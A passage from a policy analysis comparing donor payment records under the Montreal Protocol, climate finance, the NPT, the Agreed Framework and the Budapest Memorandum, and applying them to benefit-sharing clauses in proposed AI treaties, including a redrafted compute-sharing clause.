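| Target against need | Need never costed | 41%–57% (2027–2029) | No agreed estimate | Over 70% of Ukraine's estimated costs for missiles and bombers | Half the laboratory network's 2010 running costs |
| Pledged | 96% of target (2015–2024) | No pledges; parties set shares | No agreed national pledges | Congress votes the money | No pledges; WHO sends bills |
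| Paid or committed | 95% of target (2015–2024) | At least 97% for most periods since 2000 | 83% in 2020, 137% in 2024 | $212m of the first $400m lapsed | About 97% in most years, often late |
| Spent | 86% of project budget (2024) | $335m left for 2027–2029 | Total mostly counts commitments | 40% of planned aid to Ukraine by August 1996 | 61% of the preparedness budget after three-quarters of 2022–2023 |
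| Result | Training and clinics, few reactors | CFCs almost gone; HCFC use below the limit | Parties dispute whether donors met it | No warheads left in three countries | Better surveillance; vaccine contracts untested |

The IAEA's fund and the influenza payments show that donors can pay reliably without a legal duty. Donors can also deliver without sharing control. The Defense Department decided what to buy for Ukraine, and the aid arrived, though late.

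Strong wording is not enough to make donors pay. The climate convention says donors "shall" provide money, yet they met their later $100 billion goal two years late. A dedicated fund with shared control is not enough either. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the Green Climate Fund's board, but this did not prevent the American and British cuts.

The Multilateral Fund got a smaller budget in 2026 under the same treaty promise, voting rule and method of dividing the bill as in 2023, so those features did not protect it and cannot explain the cut. Unspent money is a better explanation. Recipients may also have lost leverage, because most have ratified the Kigali Amendment and leaving the treaty would expose them to its trade ban.

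These comparisons leave three possible explanations for reliable payment: each payer received a specific bill, the total was modest, or the payer expected to benefit. Where several payers shared the cost, those that received individual bills paid nearly all they owed, but their bills were also small. The $100 billion climate goal had no individual shares and was more than 600 times the Multilateral Fund's yearly contributions in 2021–2023, so these cases cannot show whether the money would have arrived on time if every government had owed a set part of it.

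A government may not pay even a small bill with a published share if it rejects the purpose, as the American debt to the climate secretariat shows. This suggests that the payer's own interest matters, but interest is the hardest of the three factors to test fairly, because one can usually find some benefit to a government after it has paid. A fair test would have to measure the expected benefit beforehand, as the EPA did for ozone.

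The recipients' leverage explains why they were offered money or other benefits better than it explains why the promises were kept. Others negotiated because Ukraine had warheads, Indonesia had virus samples, and India was expected to use many more refrigerators. But the United States kept paying for work in Ukraine after the last warheads had left, and IAEA members pay their shares even though most recipients could do little if the payments stopped.

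### Was ozone simply an easier problem?

The fund's critics can argue that its design hardly mattered because the problem was easy. Barrett concedes much of this in a note, calling the initial conditions "unusually favourable". Ozone depletion threatened every country, replacing the chemicals was fairly cheap, and the companies that made them were best placed to make the substitutes. DeSombre adds that the chemicals were man-made and had a limited range of uses. Fossil fuels, by contrast, supply energy to almost every part of the economy, and the companies that sell them have no similar advantage in selling wind turbines.

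The ozone problem looks easy partly because the treaty succeeded. In 1986 the American industry's lobby group predicted that fully satisfactory alternatives would not be available "in the foreseeable future". Sunstein thinks progress on substitutes helped win over American companies that year, and European officials suspected that the companies had developed them in secret. DeSombre disagrees, saying that DuPont had stopped its research around 1980 and resumed it only in 1986, once international rules looked likely. Many substitutes cost five to ten times as much as CFCs, so developing them made commercial sense only if customers would have to buy them. An American tax on CFCs then helped close the price gap.

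*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2025) tested whether the treaty had encouraged this research by comparing patents on CFC substitutes with patents on molecules that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone. After governments signed the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose substantially relative to patents on the other molecules. According to a summary of the research, almost all the science and innovation on substitutes came after Montreal.

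This is good evidence against the claim that the treaty came about because substitutes already existed, since the comparison group controls for any general growth in chemical patents. It does not isolate the fund's effect, however, because companies were responding at the same time to limits in rich countries, national taxes and the prospect of a world market. The research also succeeded quickly, which no treaty could have guaranteed.

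The case of HFC-23, a by-product of refrigerant manufacture, shows how much the payment rule can affect the cost of cutting the same gas. Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, factories in developing countries could earn credits for destroying HFC-23 and sell them to buyers in rich countries. Barrett cites an estimate by Michael Wara that the same reductions could have been made for less than €100 million, which is €4.6 billion less than the credits were worth. Some factories could earn almost twice as much from credits as from selling refrigerant, which gave them a reason to make more refrigerant. Paying only the incremental cost, as the Multilateral Fund does, would have avoided most of this expense.

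The bill was therefore small partly because of how the treaty and its fund were designed. The ozone problem was cheaper to solve than climate change under almost any rules, but the fund's rules kept the cost down further, and the treaty helped create the substitutes that made compliance affordable. Another treaty that copied the fund's voting rules and scale of contributions would not have the same advantages if no substitute existed or if the main producers expected to lose from the treaty.

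### Evidence that would separate the explanations

There are eight possible explanations for why the Multilateral Fund delivered: precise wording, shared control, assessed shares, a small bill, donors' interests, companies' gains, trade limits and recipients' leverage. Even if each were either present or absent, they could combine in 256 ways, and the five cases cover at most five of those. Studying the many countries within the Montreal Protocol could reveal more than studying a few more treaties.

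The dates on which countries ratified the Protocol could help show whether trade limits or money mattered most. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) uses these dates to estimate whether one government's decision to join sped up or slowed down others. Researchers could add data on each country's CFC imports, CFC production and expected grants. If trade limits mattered most, countries that relied on members for CFCs should have joined early, whether or not they expected large grants. If money mattered most, the countries with the highest conversion costs should have joined soon after the 1990 agreement on the fund.

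The Multilateral Fund has had almost fifty donors, which allows a similar test of why governments pay. A study could compare donors that have their own makers of substitutes with those that don't, and donors whose populations face a high risk of skin cancer with those at lower risk. Comparing what the same government paid in the same year to the Multilateral Fund and to voluntary environmental funds would help rule out recessions and elections as the cause of any difference.

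The 2024–2026 budget is the clearest test of whether donors paid reliably because their bill was small, since it was almost 80% larger than the previous budget. If the new contributions within it also rose sharply and donors still paid about 97% of them, their earlier reliability did not depend on the bill staying at its old level. A marked fall in the share paid would be harder to interpret, because several large donors were cutting their overall foreign aid in the same years.

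## How unmet promises affected later negotiations

Donors and recipients usually meet again at the next replenishment or review conference, and by then the recipients know how much of the last promise the donors kept. A shortfall may change what recipients demand or concede, or it may only give them a better argument for something they already wanted.

To judge whether a broken promise changed a government's position or was only cited to support it, we need to know what the government wanted before the promise failed. If it then makes a new demand that addresses the way the promise failed, the failure probably mattered. A country that received its money late, for example, might insist on payment in advance. A refusal is informative when the government loses something by refusing, and a change to the text suggests that the other side accepted at least part of the complaint. Private records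 and interviews help establish motives. Speeches are weak evidence, since a delegation has reason to bring up a broken promise whether or not it influenced its position.

### From $100 billion to $300 billion

When governments extended the $100 billion climate goal in 2015, they also agreed to set, before 2025, a new goal of at least $100 billion a year. Formal work on the new goal began in 2022, after donors had missed the 2020 deadline, and ended in Baku in November 2024. Bansard, Eni-ibukun and colleagues (2024), in *Summary of the 2024 Baku Climate Change Conference*, report that the G-77 and China asked for $1.3 trillion a year by 2030. Developed countries wanted richer developing countries to pay too. They put no figure of their own into any draft, although figures of $200 billion to $300 billion circulated informally. The least developed countries and small island states sought guaranteed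 minimums of $220 billion and $39 billion (the summary prints "million", evidently by mistake), which together equal 86% of the amount agreed at the conference.

The new goal is at least $300 billion a year by 2035. The decision also calls on "all actors" to increase finance to at least $1.3 trillion a year by then, so no particular government owes the larger sum.

| Complaint about the old goal | What the 2024 decision contains | Firmer than before? |
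|---|---|---|
| The rich countries' own organisation did the counting | Reports every two years from 2028 by a UN committee; a review in 2030 | Somewhat |
| Too little money went through climate funds | "Pursue efforts" to at least triple the main funds' yearly payments by 2030, from 2022 levels | Yes, but only as an effort |
| Money was hard to get | A special assessment of access in 2030 | Slightly |
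| No donor had a set share | "Developed countries taking the lead" | No |
| Nobody had defined what counts | Public and private money from "a wide variety of sources" | No |
| Too much came as loans | Acknowledges a need for grants and very cheap loans | No target |
| Too little reached the poorest | Refers to their needs | No minimum |

"Taking the lead" is arguably looser than the old "jointly", because it leaves room for other countries' money to fill the total.

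Climate finance has to grow by about 7% a year to reach $300 billion from the 2024 total of $136.7 billion, which is slower than the 11% a year it grew from 2016 to 2024. Part of the increase will come from a change in counting, because the parties recorded their intention to count all of the development banks' climate finance, not just developed countries' share. This would have added $20.8 billion in 2024, about an eighth of the gap between that year's total and the new goal.

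Nigeria's delegate called the $300 billion goal an "insult". India's delegate objected that the conference president had adopted the decision before she could speak. The president promised to record the objections, but the decision stood. Cuba's delegate suggested that, after inflation, $300 billion was less than the original $100 billion. This is unlikely, because American prices would have to more than double between 2024 and 2035 for that to be true. At 2.5% annual inflation, the new goal will be worth about $157 billion in 2009 prices.

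The missed 2020 date explains only part of what developing countries asked for. In 2008 the G-77 and China had already proposed that rich countries pay 0.5% to 1% of their national income, so the demand for a larger sum with a fixed basis is older than the $100 billion goal. The $1.3 trillion figure came from estimates of need. The clauses on reporting and access are more likely to have resulted from the shortfall, because they address problems that recipients had experienced.

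The parties at Baku did not settle the dispute over whether donors had met the old goal. Developed countries wanted the conference to recognise that they had met it, and they opposed developing countries' request for a common definition of climate finance. In the end, the parties only noted a committee's progress report.

### The return to Article 9.1

Developing countries then turned to Article 9.1 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which developed countries "shall provide financial resources" to developing ones, continuing their obligations under the 1992 convention. This duty is binding but specifies no amount, and the $300 billion goal doesn't make clear who owes the money. The Like-Minded Developing Countries, a group that includes India and China, proposed an agenda item on Article 9.1 for the 2025 conference in Belém. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *UN Climate Change Conference*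 (2025), the African Group wanted a work programme that would cover how donors would share the burden, and the Arab Group wanted common accounting methods. Small island states proposed that donors include finance in their national climate plans.

The conference set up a two-year work programme on climate finance that covers Article 9.1, but in the context of Article 9 as a whole. This compromise lets donors bring private money and other contributors into the discussion, since later paragraphs of the article cover them. Governments also called for efforts to at least triple adaptation finance by 2035, but did not name a baseline year. Delegates can therefore now raise burden-sharing in an official programme, but no donor has accepted a share.

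### Nuclear assistance at the review conferences

Recipients of nuclear assistance had their best chance to demand more in 1995, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty's first 25-year term ended and its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for fixed periods. The nuclear powers badly wanted a permanent treaty, so developing countries could have asked for firmer promises of assistance in exchange.

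At the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference, many delegations wanted "indefinite extension plus", the conference president, Jayantha Dhanapala, recalled in an interview for *Delegate Perspectives on the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference* (Welsh, 1995). The "plus" was mainly further commitments to disarm. Indonesia and South Africa proposed linking the extension to stronger reviews and a set of agreed principles, according to the Arms Control Association's *The NPT in 1995*. A South African delegate told Welsh that his government did not want conditions that could end the treaty if the nuclear powers broke them, so the principles were politically rather than legally binding.

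The principles added little on peaceful uses. The text, which the Federation of American Scientists (1996) reproduces, states that the existing undertakings on exchange of equipment and information "should be fully implemented". It also encourages the IAEA to seek "predictable and assured" funding for technical assistance. Iran made sure it could raise the issue of export controls in several committees, according to the Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), but delegates accepted almost all of the report on peaceful uses. They extended the treaty but could not adopt a final declaration, mainly because they disagreed over disarmament.

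There are two accounts of why the doubters gave way. *A subtle call to greatness*, a journal article on American policy, argues that the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's states. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, who led the lobbying of 74 undecided countries, told Welsh that threats and bribes had not decided the matter, though he had an obvious interest in saying so. He also said that holding out became isolating and pointless once most members had declared their support, which is consistent with either account. Indonesia's ambassador warned that it would be a "betrayal" if the nuclear powers did not carry out the accompanying decisions.

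In 2010 the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty adopted a plan of 64 actions, including one to make the IAEA's resources for technical cooperation "sufficient, assured and predictable". Another encouraged states to help raise $100 million in extra contributions over five years. Naming an amount and a period partly answered complaints about Article IV. But the plan asked only states "in a position to do so" to contribute, the same wording as in the treaty, and the money was outside the IAEA's regular budget.

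No review conference has agreed on a substantive outcome since then. The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May without one, as those of 2015 and 2022 had. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated four drafts but decided not to submit one for adoption, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). He said a very important obstacle was a sentence that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats quoted anonymously in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) said the United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran refused, and also wanted the text to condemn American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

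The old complaints about assistance came up again, but they did not decide the outcome. In the Non-Aligned Movement's *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), developing countries asked for an end to restrictions on nuclear exports and for a higher Technical Cooperation Fund target, so that the IAEA could carry out its unfunded projects. The United States offered Project ASCENT, a proposal to promote non-power uses of nuclear technology. The European Leadership Network's *The NPT after New York* (2026) reports that most states without nuclear weapons were prepared to accept the final draft even though it neglected many of their priorities.

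Unmet promises of disarmament seem to have had more effect. Viet's last draft dropped or weakened many passages on disarmament. *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026), an observer's account of the final day, reports that many of the treaty's traditional supporters were indifferent to whether the draft passed. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the war with Iran and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament. But *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) notes that a single regional issue caused the deadlock in 2015, 2022 and 2026, so the conference might have failed even if the nuclear powers had kept every promise.

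### North Korea and the Agreed Framework

In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, after IAEA inspectors found signs that it had separated more plutonium than it had declared. It suspended its withdrawal and in October 1994 signed the Agreed Framework with the United States. North Korea would freeze and later dismantle the plants that could supply plutonium for weapons. In return it would get two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, and fuel oil until the first reactor was finished.

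| Promise | Who owed it | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze plutonium plants | North Korea | Within a month | Done; lasted until December 2002 |
| Fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tonnes a year | United States | From early 1995 | About 3.5 million tonnes by late 2002, often late |
| Reduce barriers to trade | Both | Within three months | Small American steps in 1995; most sanctions eased only in 2000 |
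| Two reactors, about 2,000 megawatts in total | United States, through a consortium | Target of 2003 | First concrete in August 2002; never finished |
| Full compliance with IAEA inspections | North Korea | Before key reactor parts arrived | Never happened |
| Dismantle plutonium plants | North Korea | By completion of the reactors | Never fell due |

The United States did not plan to pay for the reactors itself. In 1995 it formed a consortium with South Korea and Japan, and the consortium estimated the cost at $4.6 billion. South Korea agreed to pay 70% and Japan about $1 billion, but nobody firmly promised the rest. The United States paid for much of the oil. Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked the agreement, so the administration struggled to find enough money for the shipments.

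North Korea caused some of the delay to the reactors. It resisted a South Korean design until mid-1995. Work slowed after a North Korean submarine ran aground in South Korea in 1996 while landing agents, and again after North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998. By 2002 the first reactor was about five years behind schedule.

Both governments also broke or neglected other terms. North Korea complained that it never received the formal assurance against nuclear attack that the agreement called for. It kept its plutonium plants frozen but secretly bought uranium enrichment technology through the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In the agreement, North Korea had promised to carry out a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned enrichment, although the agreement itself contained no direct ban.

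In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about the enrichment programme. They said that North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The consortium stopped the oil shipments in December. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty, and tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The consortium had cancelled the reactors a few months earlier, after spending about $1.5 billion on them.

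North Korea seems to have begun buying enrichment technology in earnest in the late 1990s, when the promised reactors were behind schedule but their delivery date had not yet passed. That timing would fit a hedge against American default and a plan to cheat from the start equally well, and only North Korea's own records could show which it was.

The effect on later talks is easier to see. In September 2005 six governments agreed to proceed by "commitment for commitment, action for action". The next day North Korea demanded a reactor before it would dismantle anything, although the others had agreed only to discuss one "at an appropriate time". Under a 2007 plan, North Korea was to get 50,000 tonnes of oil for shutting down its reactor and the equivalent of 950,000 tonnes more as it disabled its plants, so neither side had to wait nine years for the main benefit. By 2009 the plan had broken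 down over verification. The Americans had become warier too, and that year Defense Secretary Robert Gates said he was tired of "buying the same horse twice". Delivering aid in stages limited what each side could lose, but North Korea still wanted nuclear weapons.

### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

Security assurances were part of the package for which Ukraine gave up its warheads. They took their final form in a memorandum that Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Britain signed in Budapest on 5 December 1994. The three nuclear powers promised to:

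- respect Ukraine's independence and existing borders;
- refrain from threatening or using force against it, except in self-defence or otherwise in line with the UN Charter;
- refrain from economic coercion;
- seek immediate help for it from the UN Security Council if it faced aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used";
- not use nuclear weapons against it, unless it attacked them or their allies together with a nuclear power;
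- consult if questions arose about these commitments.

None of this required anyone to defend Ukraine. Pifer recalls that American officials insisted on "assurances" because "guarantees" would have suggested the kind of commitment the United States gives its NATO allies. The Ukrainian and Russian texts use a word that normally means "guarantees", so the Americans put on record that it meant "assurances", in the weaker English sense.

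Russia broke the promises on borders and force when it seized Crimea in early 2014. Ukraine asked for consultations. American, British and Ukrainian ministers met in Paris that March, but Russia's foreign minister did not join them. Russian officials argued that the memorandum ruled out only nuclear attack, although its first two commitments cover borders and the use of force. President Putin also suggested that the revolution in Kyiv had produced a new state to which Russia owed nothing. The United States and Britain imposed sanctions and sent non-lethal aid, which was probably more than the memorandum required.

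On 19 February 2022, five days before Russia launched its full-scale invasion, President Zelensky told the Munich Security Conference that Ukraine had asked for consultations three times since 2014 without result. He said that if a fourth request failed, Ukraine would have the right to doubt the whole 1994 package.

Ukraine had wanted stronger promises from the start, and its parliament asked for security guarantees in 1993. What it would accept changed later. In talks with Russia in spring 2022, it sought guarantors that would have to respond within days of an attack by supplying weapons, closing the airspace or using armed force. In December 2024 its foreign ministry cited the Budapest Memorandum in declaring that Ukraine would accept no substitute for NATO membership. A year later Zelensky offered to give up the NATO bid in exchange for legally binding American and European guarantees.

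Some later agreements were also more specific. Britain's January 2024 agreement with Ukraine provides for consultations within 24 hours of a new Russian attack and describes the military and economic help that would follow. The 1994 Budapest Memorandum sets no deadline for consultations and does not list the help Ukraine would receive. Britain still did not promise to send troops. The agreements differ partly because Ukraine was in a stronger position by 2024, with a large army that Western governments wanted to support.

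### Agreements that followed reliable payment

The Montreal Protocol provides the best evidence of the opposite effect. In 2007, after the Multilateral Fund had been paying for conversions for 16 years, developing countries agreed to bring forward their phase-out of HCFCs from 2040 to 2030. The parties paired the earlier date with a promise that funding would be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs".

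The Kigali Amendment is a harder test because HFCs do not harm the ozone layer, so developing countries could reasonably have refused to discuss them under the Protocol. India did refuse for several years, arguing that they belonged in the climate talks. In 2015 it proposed its own amendment and demanded that donors pay the full cost of conversion. That November in Dubai, the parties agreed that if they adopted limits on HFCs, they would keep the existing fund and donors would add money to it. They adopted the Kigali Amendment in October 2016.

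Besides relying on trust, the recipients negotiated principles on which costs the fund would cover, including second conversions of factories it had already paid to convert. India and several Gulf states obtained later deadlines, and donor governments and foundations offered about $80 million for early action. But the parties could keep the existing fund and its voting rule, and they already had a working definition of incremental cost. Many of the same governments were negotiating climate finance in the same years and could not agree on what counted as such finance, so general distrust between rich and poor countries cannot explain both results. The difference might be that HFCs are a narrower problem, since only a few industries use them.

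### How much interests explain

Many scholars of international relations doubt that a record of broken promises matters much. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), Press examined records of leaders' private discussions from the crises before the Second World War and over Berlin and Cuba. He found that the leaders judged an opponent's threats by its power and interests, and gave little weight to whether it had kept its word before. The 2026 review conference fits this view, because the United States and Iran would have clashed whatever the IAEA had delivered. Climate finance fits it too, because both sides' main demands follow from who would pay.

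Evidence from lending to governments supports the opposite view. In *Reputation and International Cooperation* (2007), Tomz examined three centuries of such lending and found that investors charged more to borrowers without a good record. They were more forgiving when a default had an obvious excuse, such as a severe depression. Treaty finance is more like lending than like a military threat, because the same governments deal with each other repeatedly over measurable sums. If recipients reason as Tomz's investors did, a donor that cuts all its aid in a fiscal crisis should lose less trust than one that cancels a single fund because it rejects the fund's purpose.

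Interests also explain why governments bargained at all better than they explain the form of later bargains. North Korea wanted energy aid in 1994 and 2007, and Ukraine wanted protection from Russia in 1994 and 2022. Each had first accepted an arrangement under which it could do its part and the other side could then default, and each later held out for terms that addressed that risk.

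## What the record implies for benefit clauses in AI treaties

A treaty limiting AI would require many countries to give up large training runs or let inspectors count their chips from the start, while the promised benefits would arrive over years, if at all. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on AI systems that obey treaties, lists the continued enforcement of benefit-sharing promises among the hurdles facing agreements on advanced AI. Such agreements exist only as drafts, but governments have signed a cooperation agreement led by China, and the UN has proposed a fund.

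### What the texts promise

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs. In their preamble, which they modelled on that of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the parties seek "to preserve access to the benefits" of AI. This states an aim but obliges nobody to supply anything. The more practical benefit is permission to own and trade AI chips. Only parties may own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and sales of chips between parties have "a presumption of approval". Sales of chipmaking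 machines have no such presumption and need the consent of every member of a council that initially consists of the United States and China.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) presents an earlier draft that borrows from the NPT and from another proposal, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation. Under the draft's benefit clause, which appears in a forum post, *international treaty for global compute caps*, each party "undertakes to collaborate in good-faith for the establishment of effective measures" to distribute the potential benefits of safe AI globally.

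Governments have signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai. According to Magliveras (2026), a law professor, its aims include making AI more accessible, building members' capacity and matching countries that need AI services with those that can supply them. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has no benefit clause. It only encourages parties to help other states act consistently with the convention and join it.

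In the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text from September 2024, the UN asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" for building AI capacity. The request is in paragraph 63, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*. The Secretary-General responded by proposing a Global Fund for AI in the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025).

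The table puts the six questions asked earlier of the older promises to these clauses.

| Clause | Who owes | What | How much | By when | Who counts | If nothing comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence draft, preamble and Article VI(4) | No named supplier | Presumed approval of chip sales between parties | No quantity | No date | A technical body tracks transfers | No stated consequence |
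| Compute-cap draft | Every party | Collaboration on "effective measures" | No figure | No date | No named body | No stated consequence |
| WAICO, Articles 2 and 3 | The organisation | Capacity building, access, matching | No figure | No date | No named body | No stated consequence |
| Council of Europe convention | Nobody | No benefit promised | – | – | – | – |
| Global Digital Compact, paragraph 63 | UN Secretary-General | A report on financing options | One report | By September 2025 | UN progress page | No stated consequence |
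| Proposed Global Fund for AI | Voluntary donors | Skills, computing, data, models and national strategies | $1 billion–$3 billion at first | Two to four years | Yearly public report | No stated consequence for donors |

Only the promise of a report has both a fixed date and a named person responsible, and the Secretary-General delivered the report on time.

### The past promises they resemble

The compute-cap clause is the counterpart of Article IV of the NPT, on peaceful nuclear energy, but its wording is closer to Article VI, in which the parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race. Article IV obliges states that are able to help to co-operate in contributing, whereas the compute-cap clause obliges the parties only to collaborate on establishing measures, which would still have to be established and then carried out. If the NPT is a guide, delivery would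 depend on a separate organisation taking on the work, as the IAEA did, and the parties would argue at every review conference about whether anyone had kept the promise.

The superintelligence draft resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade limits because it reserves a product for members at almost no cost to the exporters. It should therefore appeal more to countries that import their chips than to countries that could make their own. Its stricter rule for chip-making machines resembles nuclear suppliers' restraint over enrichment technology, so buyers would probably complain of refused licences, as developing countries still do at the IAEA. Only council members would fund the coalition's regular budget, through assessed contributions. If the United States and China each paid half and one left, the other would have to double its payment.

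WAICO is most like the IAEA, which also collects dues from its members and accepts extra money from donors. WAICO's council will set a scale of dues based on members' contribution classes in the Universal Postal Union and may also consider their level of development. Magliveras finds it unclear why the drafters chose this model. Postal union members have traditionally chosen their own class, so a country's WAICO dues may partly reflect what it once agreed to pay for international post.

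The IAEA's record suggests that WAICO's members will mostly pay if their dues are modest, and that larger projects will depend on extra contributions. Most of that money would probably come from China. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, which do not include the United States, Japan or any EU country. China has tended to pay its dues under other treaties late but in full. As the main donor, it would have the most say over which projects go ahead. SESEC compares WAICO with China's Belt and Road Initiative and leaves open whether members will adopt Chinese-led standards.

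The proposed Global Fund for AI looks most like the Green Climate Fund, with voluntary contributions, no set national shares and a committee that includes representatives of both donors and recipients. It would therefore probably attract large opening pledges, followed by cancellations when governments change. The UN report includes one remedy, copying the bonds that finance the vaccine alliance Gavi. Donor governments signed legally binding pledges lasting 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges so that Gavi could spend the money early. A later government could still default on such a pledge, but investors as well as recipients would then lose money.

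### What donors had funded by late 2026

The UN's progress page for the compact, *Objective 5.9*, marks the submission of the financing report as "Completed". This is accurate, since governments had asked only for options, but the report itself provides no money to train engineers. By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a government pledge to the Global Fund for AI, though a small or unannounced commitment could have escaped notice.

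Even the full sum would give each country little if donors spread it widely. The UN counts 92 countries as vulnerable because they are landlocked, small islands or among the least developed. Divided equally among them, $1 billion to $3 billion comes to $11 million to $33 million each. Under the report's plan, a smaller group would come first, which would give each country more but leave others waiting. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, estimated from the budgets of 20 existing organisations that a body for sharing AI's benefits would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The UN's proposal works out at $250 million to $1.5 billion a year.

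The report suggests that large technology companies could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $1 billion this way would take $2 trillion to $10 trillion of transactions. The report cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets, which has raised more than $2.5 billion for the health agency Unitaid since 2006, roughly $130 million a year. But governments made airlines collect that charge, whereas the technology companies would be free to stop donating.

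Larger sums have been announced. In 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to create a $60 billion fund, and the EU launched a €200 billion investment plan, though that plan is mainly for Europe and so isn't an inducement to anyone else. The UN report warns that several announcements did not clearly identify where the money would come from, and that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from them. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that AI governance lacks systematic mechanisms for sharing benefits.

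By November 2026, WAICO had members but had barely begun to operate. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) records 29 signatories in July. The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), a blog post relaying a Foreign Ministry briefing, reports that China's legislature ratified it in November. The ministry described China as taking the lead, which suggests that few other members had ratified. Members owe no dues until the council meets and sets a scale, so it is too early to calculate a payment rate.

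### Redrafting one clause

The compute-cap clause is a good candidate for redrafting because it covers only two of the six questions, one of them vaguely. The wording below is invented, but its unit and chip register come from Scher and colleagues' draft.

| Change | New wording | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Named payers | Each party with more than 1% of all declared AI computing capacity shall contribute | The payers are the states whose signatures matter most |
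| Unit of benefit | computing time on monitored chips, in H100-equivalent hours, | Payers can't substitute training courses or old equipment |
| Quantity | using 0.25% of its declared capacity, | The bill grows with a payer's data centres |
| Date | in every calendar year from the second year after entry into force. | Payers must set capacity aside before they know the demand |
| Counting body | A committee of equal numbers of payers and recipients shall publish the hours each payer owed, offered and delivered. | The United States and China give up sole control |
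| Consequence | A payer that falls short shall pay the market price of the missing hours within six months, and has no vote on the committee until it does. | Some legislatures will refuse an automatic debt |

Scher and colleagues' draft requires each party to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, and to update the register every 90 days. The same register could determine who pays and how much. Curl recommends setting dues by a measure of what members gain, and cites the International Maritime Organization, which charges members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. Declared chips are a similar measure, but chips are easier to hide than ships. Inspectors would already be looking for hidden chips, but the clause would give parties another reason to hide them, since doing so would lower their dues.

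Suppose the payers declare 5 million H100-equivalents between them:

5,000,000 × 0.25% = 12,500 chips

12,500 chips × 8,760 hours = 109.5 million hours a year

At an assumed rent of $2.50 per chip per hour, this is worth about $274 million a year, slightly more than the low end of the UN's proposal. Fifty recipients would each have the use of 250 chips. Users can reach the chips over the internet, so payers would not have to export any hardware.

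A quantity set as a share of payers' capacity keeps its value better than a fixed number of hours. If payers doubled their capacity, recipients would get twice as much, whereas 109.5 million hours fixed in a treaty would slowly become a token amount. The Pandemic Agreement likewise asks manufacturers for a percentage of production. A share would create uncertainty for finance ministries, which would probably demand a ceiling.

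The choice of unit depends on what the benefit is for. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* groups the motives into inclusive economic growth, technological self-determination and geopolitical aims such as cooperation on AI governance. Computing time suits a government that wants its own engineers to build things, while one that mainly wants better diagnosis in rural clinics might prefer a finished product and the staff to run it. The clause could let recipients exchange computing hours for services at a published rate, though providers and recipients would argue about the rate.

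The choice of who counts the payments matters because the superintelligence draft gives each council member a veto over the technical body's decisions, so the two largest payers could block an unfavourable count of their own payments. Developing countries already object to the OECD counting climate finance because it is the donors' own organisation. Equal seats on the counting body would meet that objection, but the United States and China may not let smaller states audit their computing capacity.

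The consequence of underfunding was the hardest part to adapt. Under the Montreal Protocol, an underfunded recipient can pause the non-compliance procedure, and a pause of a few months does little harm to the ozone layer. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can be allowed to create superintelligence even once, and on that view no shortfall in benefits could excuse a banned training run. The redraft therefore penalises the payer and leaves the recipient's duties in place. This is safer for everyone else, but the recipient loses the leverage that the Montreal procedure provides.

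Curl suggests that an AI organisation could enforce its dues by withholding computing resources, scientific reports or emergency assistance. This would work on a recipient that owes dues but would have little effect on a payer that owns the computers.

### Where the comparison with older treaties breaks down

Companies own most of the chips and models that an AI treaty would draw on, so a government that promises computing time has to buy it, tax it or order companies to supply it. Curl notes that AI companies are reluctant to give others much access to their models, because competitors could use that access to train their own. WHO's long effort to sign influenza supply contracts shows how slow negotiating with companies can be. An AI treaty could give governments more leverage than negotiation alone. In the superintelligence draft, data centres stay privately owned but are monitored, so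 a government could require owners to set aside 0.25% of capacity as a condition of running them.

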